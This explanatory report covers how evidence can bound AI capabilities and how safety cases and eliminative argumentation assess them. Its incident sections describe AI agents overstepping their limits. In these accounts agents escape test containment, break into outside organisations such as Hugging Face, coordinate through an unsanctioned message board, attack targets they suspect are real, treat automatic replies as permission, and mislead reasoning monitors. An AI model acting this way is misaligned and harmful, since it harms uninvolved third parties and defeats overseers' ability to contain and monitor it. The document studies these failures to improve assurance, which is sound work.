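OpenAI can also afford to imitate an attacker who has millions of dollars, while a university or small company often can't. Scaling the required effort to the potential harm would help, because a weak, narrow model needs a much shorter test, but a small developer with a highly capable model would still face the full cost.

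### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have long relied on failed attacks as evidence that a cipher is secure. Nobody has proved that AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, is hard to break. The US standards agency NIST chose its design in 2000 after an open competition, and researchers have published attempts to break it ever since. The best known way to recover a key from the full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far too slow to be practical. Much faster attacks work only on weakened versions with at most seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The gap between seven rounds and ten gives cryptographers something like a measured safety margin, which AI developers lack.

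A long record of withstanding attack can end abruptly. SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, was based on an idea from 2011. NIST was still considering it in the summer of 2022, when the researchers Castryck and Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

An AI model is much less suited to this kind of trust than a cipher. The design of AES is public and fixed, so anyone can attack it offline, and every year of failed attacks adds to the same record. A successful attack is also easy to recognise, because it recovers the key faster than guessing would. AI developers often keep their weights secret and replace their models within months, and each new model starts with almost no record. The design of the machines and network barriers that contain a model can last longer. If developers published that design and kept it unchanged, researchers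 could attack it for years, and the record would still count when the model inside changed.

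## What incidents and everyday use reveal

Ordinary use puts a system into situations that neither hired attackers nor anyone else thought to set up, and it does so on a much larger scale. If customers ran the model in the network example ten million times a day, that would be about 7,000 runs a minute, more than most tests of agents include in total.

In 2026, incidents and everyday use refuted several bound claims that developers and testers had relied on. The largest case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and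 obtained some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board.

The containment claim failed here largely because of an assumption about capability. OpenAI had chosen its controls for the threat as it then understood it, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the surrounding software. A behaviour claim also failed, because some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on.

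On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests built by an outside partner, with the usual cyber safeguards off. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, so the containment claim was false before they did anything. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and 15 outside systems installed its malicious software.

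Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Google has reportedly confirmed that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems. Either case would refute a claim that the model involved stays out of systems it has no permission to enter. Whether containment also failed depends on whether the developer had meant to keep the model off the internet.

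Events since October are less clear. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an AI-powered hack that disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but this could have been a criminal using an AI tool. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any model has entered an outside organisation without being told to since the cases above.

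### Conditions missing from the tests

Several of these cases involved tasks that the models could not complete by permitted means. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

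Some conditions arose by coincidence. In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar accident at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI. The fictional target's name matched a real web domain, and the model broke into that site.

These conditions are not hard to reproduce once someone has thought of them. Anthropic has since added an exercise that has no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. AISI found earlier incidents useful for assessing new models. But it warned that a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, and nobody yet has a reliable method for that.

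### How often models went out of bounds

AISI had its own incident, and its *Incident Report* provides one of the few measured rates. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

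Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.0 to 14.6 per cent. The rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21 per cent (interval 10 to 36), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none, but each had only about nine runs, and zero in nine is compatible with a rate as high as 28 per cent.

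Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within scope, which may have raised the rate.

No agent broke out of AISI's test environment, so the failure was in the agents' behaviour. AISI had not instructed them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and did not reconsider that decision soon enough as models improved.

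AISI later tested for similar behaviour inside a simulation, again with the classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of runs, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these rates. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

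OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives another figure for Sol, from AISI's earlier work on cheating in cyber tests.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
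|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Unsanctioned action towards real people or organisations | 2.9% (1 of 35) | Not included |
| AISI, simulation | Completed supply-chain attack out of scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, cyber tests | Attempt to complete the task by out-of-scope or forbidden means | 12.6% | Not included |
| OpenAI, scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

The tests count different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra was the much safer model, and one who saw only AISI's simulation would conclude the opposite. Neither test measures a general tendency to stay in bounds. A few days after release, OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

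### Why a clean record can be misleading

A record of use is reliable only to the extent that people are likely to notice violations. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI's monitoring flagged further activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach without OpenAI's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

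Anthropic's delay was longer, about seven months for one case. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a fourth from January because it had overlooked the relevant transcripts. It found that case in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The Medicare break-in reportedly took from June to August to come to light, and the Gemini case from May to September.

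Delays like these reduce the amount of use that a clean record covers. Suppose customers have used the network model for four months without a reported attack, and use has doubled each month. If violations take two months to surface, the record covers only the first two months, a fifth of all use. If they take four months, it covers nothing. The zero-failure formula would still produce a reassuring bound from the full count of runs.

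Better monitoring would help, though a model's own output can mislead the monitor. Anthropic's new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case in testing because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic itself had accepted much the same explanation in July and later withdrew it. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

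### Aviation's service history

Aviation's record is stronger partly because airlines can't choose what goes into it. In the United States, they must report listed failures, such as certain engine shutdowns in flight, to the FAA within days. They must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and the Board investigates independently of the manufacturer. Flight recorders run whether or not the crew notices a problem.

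Much of the public evidence about the 2026 AI cases comes from companies' own accounts and from reviews whose terms the companies helped set. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader, running for at least eight weeks and giving access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Decoder reports that METR argues for independent investigations that would also examine whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would address the cause.

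A public register that depends on the press will miss any violation that nobody has noticed or published. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that draws on news articles. The summary in its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is marked as AI-generated.

Airlines also log their flight hours, so investigators can calculate a rate. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of flight hours. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts it first searched. All four cases involved seven runs, or one in 69 million of the larger set, most of which gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. A developer could accurately quote any of these figures, but the last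 is the most relevant to a claim about what the model does in such a situation, although it comes from a simulation.

Finally, each new AI model starts a new record, whereas an aircraft type may add to the same one for decades. In Anthropic's recreation, two newer models took such actions about 30 per cent of the time, so the older model's record would have overstated how often they did so. An older model's record can also easily understate a newer model's capability. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

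The models had no internet access in that test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that their safeguards were disabled, that no security team was responding, and that a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result shows that Sol's failures were no basis for a bound on its successors, but given these conditions, it doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company.

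### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can try to gain experience at lower risk by starting with a few users. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations. In the network example, suppose the model breaches its bound once in a million runs and a breach takes 60 days to discover. At ten million runs a day, about 600 breaches would occur before anyone learned of the first. If the first stage were limited to 10,000 runs a day, the expected number over the same 60 days would be 0.6.

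The small stage also provides less evidence. After 60 days it has produced 600,000 runs, and if all of them are clean, the upper confidence bound is five breaches per million, or 50 a day at full scale. The developer would have to wait another 60 days to learn whether the last runs had been clean. Selected customers are unlikely to attack the model's safeguards, so this evidence would mainly concern accidents in their kind of use. A sensible plan would increase use gradually, wait between increases for at least as long as violations usually take to surface, and stop when one appears, as OpenAI did when it delayed some training after the break-in.

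A staged release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anthropic's cases and AISI's incident also happened during testing. Deployment therefore starts with the developer's own use of the model, and a rule that applies only from public release begins too late. OpenAI now accepts that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

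The people at risk in these stages are often outsiders. Volunteers in a drug trial consent to the risk, and somebody monitors them for side effects. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test, and had to detect or repair the effects themselves. A regulator that accepts early use as evidence could at least require developers to monitor that use in real time, quickly warn the people affected and give outside investigators the full logs.

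## Safety cases for inability claims

When the developer of the network model applies to release it, the evidence may include a low score on the simulated attack, a forecast made before training, and notes from hired hackers who tried for a month and failed. None of these is enough to establish the bound claim, so someone still has to write a safety case, which explains how they fit together and what they leave out.

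Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the network example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The outcome the developer has to show | The model cannot complete the simulated attack without human help |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model failed under conditions as favourable as any an attacker could arrange |
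| Evidence | Test results, forecasts, outside reports | Scores at several token budgets, and the hackers' notes |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | This version of the model, for one year, with a stated amount of further training |

The objective of a safety case has to be an outcome, so a developer that has fully followed a testing standard must still explain why following it makes the system safe enough. Reviewers also start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

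According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, the company chooses the method and must justify the result. This is convenient for AI, where nobody yet knows which rules to write, but it also lets a developer choose the argument that suits it. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

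### The inability argument in six claims

*Safety Cases* gives the standard form of an inability argument. It relies on a *red team*, a group of people who play the attacker, and on *fine-tuning*, which is further training for a particular purpose. The developer has to defend six claims:

1. The red team has listed ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them, for instance if anyone could download the model.
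2. The red team has designed *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out anything on the list.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at these tasks.
5. The system will still fail as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period the case covers.
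6. The red team is about as good as real users, and as the system itself, at finding ways to cause the harm.

The fourth claim matters most in the network example. The declared bound is defined in terms of the simulation itself, so the simulation can serve as the proxy task and the first two claims need little defence. The third is a test result that an inspector can reproduce. But a failed test shows only that the model did not complete the attack, and the developer needs the fourth claim to conclude that the model was unable to complete it.

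The developer could support that claim by fine-tuning the model on logs of successful human attacks. *Safety Cases* treats this kind of training as the best method available, and counts a model's failure after it as strong evidence of inability. That evidence covers only strategies like those in the logs, and a model that can't follow a human expert's route through the network may be able to take another. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence still. The experiments with password-locked models give a little support to training on good examples, which often recovered a hidden ability, though mostly in small models and on much shorter tasks.

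*Safety Cases* predicts that the sixth claim will be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best possible harness. It suggests that the developer could argue that future harnesses will improve results only slightly, but this is hard to believe after changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. It also suggests that the developer could monitor progress in harnesses and reassess when necessary. This is more realistic, but part of the safety case would then rest on the developer's promise to do so instead of on evidence.

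### A template for cyberattacks

If the regulator cares about real companies, and the simulation matters only as evidence of what the model could do to them, the second claim needs a much longer defence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a possible version of that defence for claims about a model's hacking ability.

The template breaks a broad claim down into claims that a test can support, mainly through *decomposition*, which splits a claim into parts, and *substitution*, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Decomposition depends on the side-claim that the parts cover everything that matters, and substitution depends on the side-claim that the substitute resembles the original closely enough.

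The broad claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this into claims about familiar kinds of attack and claims about new ones. For the familiar kinds, the developer describes *risk models*, each with an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the network example, one might involve an amateur who uses the AI model to steal files from a small company. The developer concentrates on the risk models that require the least skill, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with these probably can't help with anything harder.

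The developer next turns each risk model into proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and uses expert opinion or experiments to show that success at them predicts success at real attacks. The developer then tests the AI model alone, under human supervision, or in trials with human users. The results should show that an attacker using the AI model performs no better than someone at the skill level the risk model assumes. In Goemans and colleagues' example, a technical non-expert should not become as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

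In this template, the simulated attack is a proxy task for the model working alone. If the model fails, its failure is some evidence that it could not rob a small company by itself. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not help the amateur do so, because the amateur might get past the step where the model stalls and let it do the rest. The developer would need a trial with human users to test that possibility.

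Inferring that a system can't carry out harder attacks because it fails at the easiest ones is also less reliable for AI than for people. A person who can't break into an office network usually can't sabotage a factory either, but a model may not find tasks difficult in the same order people do. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview failed early in AISI's industrial simulation, in the office part, so its skill at the industrial part remained unknown.

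A developer cannot list or test new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on evidence that the developer will monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and respond effectively. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. Good monitoring may help a developer notice a new attack, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to invent one. This branch of an inability case therefore depends on the developer's response, and it is weakest for a model with published weights.

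Goemans and colleagues deliberately don't define "unacceptable" risk with a number, because they think linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a precision that nobody has. Buhl and colleagues had set a limit in their own illustration, which requires the developer to show less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Leaving out the number reflects the limits of the evidence better, but the reviewer must then decide how much risk is too much.

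### Why the argument expires

An inability argument can become invalid even if the model doesn't change. Buhl and colleagues therefore include an expiry condition in the scope of their illustration. It includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and harnesses, and another for additional training. Once improvements exceed these buffers, the developer has to prepare a new case.

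An inability argument can also stop working for a whole line of models, because each new model is usually more capable. For systems with much more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that safeguards are effective or that the system will not use those capabilities. *Safety Cases* predicts a similar order, with developers relying first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference to AI advisers.

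Events in 2026 support this prediction for hacking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August, OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability", and on 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned run to establish "more evidence of alignment". By then OpenAI was looking for evidence about behaviour, since more hacking tests could hardly have restored an inability claim.

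The word "may" in the August statement is important because an inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer rule out the ability. This can happen well before anyone demonstrates the ability.

The inability argument can still be made for some dangers. METR, for example, concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. A regulator could accept an inability case for one danger and require containment for another, even in the same model.

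### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that most safety cases for frontier AI start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. In established practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to use because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and testing is one of many steps in that process.

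The criticism fairly describes the inability argument, since all six of its claims could be made about a model whose development history is unknown. A developer could strengthen its case with earlier decisions, such as leaving material about hacking out of the training data. But it would still have to test how the omission affected the model's abilities, so a record of those decisions would supplement the tests without replacing them. Buhl and colleagues do note that some industries start the safety case before development, and the cyber template includes a procedure for revising the case.

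Feakins and colleagues also warn of *paper safety*, where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the most serious dangers.

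An AI developer could make the same mistake by starting from the fact that none of its earlier models completed the network attack. It would then treat each new failure as confirmation, and nobody would ask whether the harness was broken. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators also review a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, but they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Rejecting them as a replacement is a weak reason not to have someone write one alongside the safety case. The Nimrod team seems to have needed that safeguard. The most useful risk case would give specific reasons for doubt, or defeaters, that the developer has to answer.

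Feakins and colleagues report a different objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's doubt that companies will produce strong enough cases in time. For a system that outperforms top human experts, the developer would have to rule out theft of the weights by the most capable states and deliberate deception by the system. The developer might think deception unlikely but be unable to show that to an auditor. If its rivals kept training, it would also have a strong commercial reason not to wait. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that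 a company will sometimes stop, but Greenblatt was thinking of a pause that might last years.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

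Under OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, as 卜 reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

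This specifies who can stop a run, but not how strong the evidence they demand should be. A full safety case is only the ideal, so a run could apparently continue on documentation that falls short of one, and OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify its practices. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. That exclusion leaves the guidelines open to Feakins and colleagues' complaint about cases that cover one stage of a system's life.

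OpenAI has since extended the approach. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends heavily on isolated machines and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. Most of this supports claims about containment and behaviour, so a developer that wanted to show inability could reuse little of it.

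In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi considered the September guidelines a large improvement, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the habit of listing risks one by one, which misses any risk left off the list. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This is sensible, because a blocked escape attempt refutes a claim that the model would not try to escape, even though it does not refute the claim that the model is contained.

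The people with a veto all work for OpenAI, which makes outside checks more important. In November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it says will complement its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

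On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it wants to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common thresholds. Such a threshold could give safety cases a shared expiry point, with a new case due whenever a model's perplexity falls below an agreed value. It would work less well for inability claims, because models with equal perplexity aren't necessarily equally skilled at hacking, and a better harness can make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

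## Eliminative argumentation and the removal of doubts

*Eliminative argumentation* is a method for deciding how far to believe a safety case. Reviewers look for specific reasons why a claim might be wrong, and become more confident only as they remove those reasons. Adding up the favourable evidence instead can mislead. The Nimrod aircraft's engineers had 30 years of flying as evidence that it was safe, and still missed its worst dangers.

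In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that a successful test justifies more confidence only if it removes a reason for doubt that somebody has identified. They developed the idea further in a 2015 report. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". If a fault in the harness makes the network attack impossible to complete, 10,000 failed runs are no better as evidence than 200, because more runs don't remove the doubt about the harness.

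Francis Bacon proposed this kind of reasoning in the 17th century, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later built a theory of *Baconian probability* on it. A Baconian probability of zero means that nobody has yet removed any reason for doubting a claim. The claim may well be true, whereas a claim with an ordinary probability of zero is never true.

The term defeater comes from the study of *defeasible* reasoning, in which new information may overturn a sensible conclusion. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, credit the American philosopher Pollock with one of the first formal systems for such arguments.

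### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the kinds of defeater with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird":

| Kind | What it attacks | Tweety |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim, with a counterexample | Tweety is a penguin |
| Undermining | The evidence, with a reason to think it invalid | Tweety is really a bat |
| Undercutting | The inference, with a condition under which the evidence is sound but the conclusion is still in doubt | Tweety is too young to fly |

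To find undercutting defeaters, the developer has to write down the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, which most arguments leave unstated. Each answer to a doubt is also open to doubt, so the argument branches. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) describes how a branch may end. Reviewers may accept a piece of evidence without further doubt and mark it "OK". They may also mark a remaining doubt "residual" if they decide it is small enough to tolerate. A branch may also be unfinished, because the evidence isn't available yet or nobody has developed that part of the argument.

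### The network claim worked through

Suppose the developer of the network model bases its claim on 200 runs without a success. To save time, its testers used a small version of the simulated network, with 10 machines instead of 40. The argument then has three parts:

- **Claim:** the model cannot complete the attack on the full network without human help.
- **Evidence:** the model completed the attack in none of 200 runs on the small network.
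- **Inference rule:** if the model fails every run on the small network, it cannot complete the attack on the full one.

Reviewers raise five defeaters. By convention, those that rebut or undercut begin with "unless" and those that undermine begin with "but".

| Kind | Defeater | What the developer finds | How the branch ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Unless another team has made the model complete the attack | A contractor reported a success, but the log shows that an employee typed in a password | Removed |
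| Undermining | But the harness deleted the model's notes halfway through | This was true, so the developer repairs the harness and repeats all 200 runs, again without a success | Removed |
| Undermining | But the tested version is not the one for release | The two sets of weights are identical | Removed |
| Undercutting | Unless 200 runs are too few to reveal a rare success | The upper confidence bound is 1.5 per cent | Developer proposes to accept it as residual |
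| Undercutting | Unless the full network offers an easier route | Nobody has run the model on the full network | Unresolved |

The doubt about the harness was justified, and the developer removed it by changing the test. A weak harness undermines the evidence if the evidence is stated as "the model failed 200 fair runs", because that statement is then wrong. It undercuts the inference if the evidence is stated as "the model failed 200 runs", which remains true but supports much less. Which label the doubt gets matters little as long as somebody raises it.

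The last defeater leaves the top claim unproven. An attack on the larger network might take longer, but that network also has more machines on which someone may have left a usable password. Another 10,000 runs on the small network would not settle the question. The developer could instead run the model on the full network, where enough failures would remove the doubt and a single success would refute the claim. It could also narrow the claim to the small network, which would remove the doubt immediately but would not answer the regulator's question.

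### Why three out of five is not 60 per cent

Goodenough and colleagues write the result as i|n, meaning that i of the n identified doubts have been removed. The network claim scores 3|5, read as "three out of five". Once reviewers split a general doubt into more specific ones, only the specific ones count. Their own example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. It has six specific doubts, including that the design review is outdated and that the logs are inaccurate. Four are removed, leaving the doubts that the test users were untypical and that the conditions of use were untypical, so the score is 4|6.

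The score is not a fraction, so 4|6 does not mean that the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. The score depends partly on how finely reviewers divide their doubts. If they split the doubt about the harness into doubts about memory, tools and time limits, and the developer removed all three, the network claim would go from 3|5 to 5|7 even though nobody had learned anything new. A case at 80|100 also has far more wrong with it than one at 4|5, because 20 doubts remain instead of one. Goodenough and colleagues therefore pay little attention to n, and mainly want readers to look at the remaining doubts.

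The 1.5 per cent in the table, by contrast, is a statistical bound on the success rate under the test conditions. The defeaters concern whether those conditions match the claim. Reviewers need both the bound and the defeaters, because a very low calculated risk is weak evidence if the argument behind it may be flawed.

### Assurance 2.0 and residual doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has a stricter rule for unresolved doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. First, the developer builds a positive case that leads from evidence to the top claim. Second, people build a negative case by looking for defeaters and trying to resolve them. Third, the developer records any doubts that survive, and someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The aim is an *indefeasible*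 justification, one tested so thoroughly that reviewers are confident no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

While a defeater is open, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. Suppose the network claim supports the claim that the model would not help amateurs rob small companies, which supports the claim that releasing it poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The open question about the full network leaves all three unsupported, however good the rest of the case is. They remain unsupported if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute the doubt, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. If an investigation confirms a defeater that directly contradicts a claim, such as a genuine success by another team, the claim is false.

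A developer can ask for a doubt to be accepted as residual, but only if it is minor. Somebody then has to assess how likely and how severe the harm would be, and explicitly accept the risk. The doubt about 200 runs doesn't look minor. If the model succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time, an attacker who could start again 50 times would have a slightly better than even chance of completing the attack. More runs can reduce this doubt because it is about the number of runs. With 10,000 clean runs, the upper confidence bound would be 0.03 per cent, and 50 tries would give the attacker at most about a 1.5 per cent chance. A regulator might accept that as residual.

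Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't appear to include a method for assessing these risks. They also find that, because the cyber safety case template relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, reviewers who doubt the monitoring have to assess the risk from attacks that nobody can yet describe. This problem is likely to recur with AI. They suggest more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand an unexpected attack, but don't work out how a developer would show it. They also propose a separate category for doubts about events outside the developer's control.

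### A trial on part of a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small, hypothetical part of the cyber template. The claim is that if someone uses the AI system for a new type of attack, the developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the system down within one more. Each step needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. A final side-claim, that no time passes between the steps, brings the total to seven components.

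To show how confidence combines, they assigned each component an invented probability between 60 and 90 per cent. If the components are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives about 17 per cent for the whole claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is zero.

For the whole claim to reach 95 per cent, each of the seven components would need about 99.3 per cent under either method. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3 per cent to be extremely difficult to reach, particularly for judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

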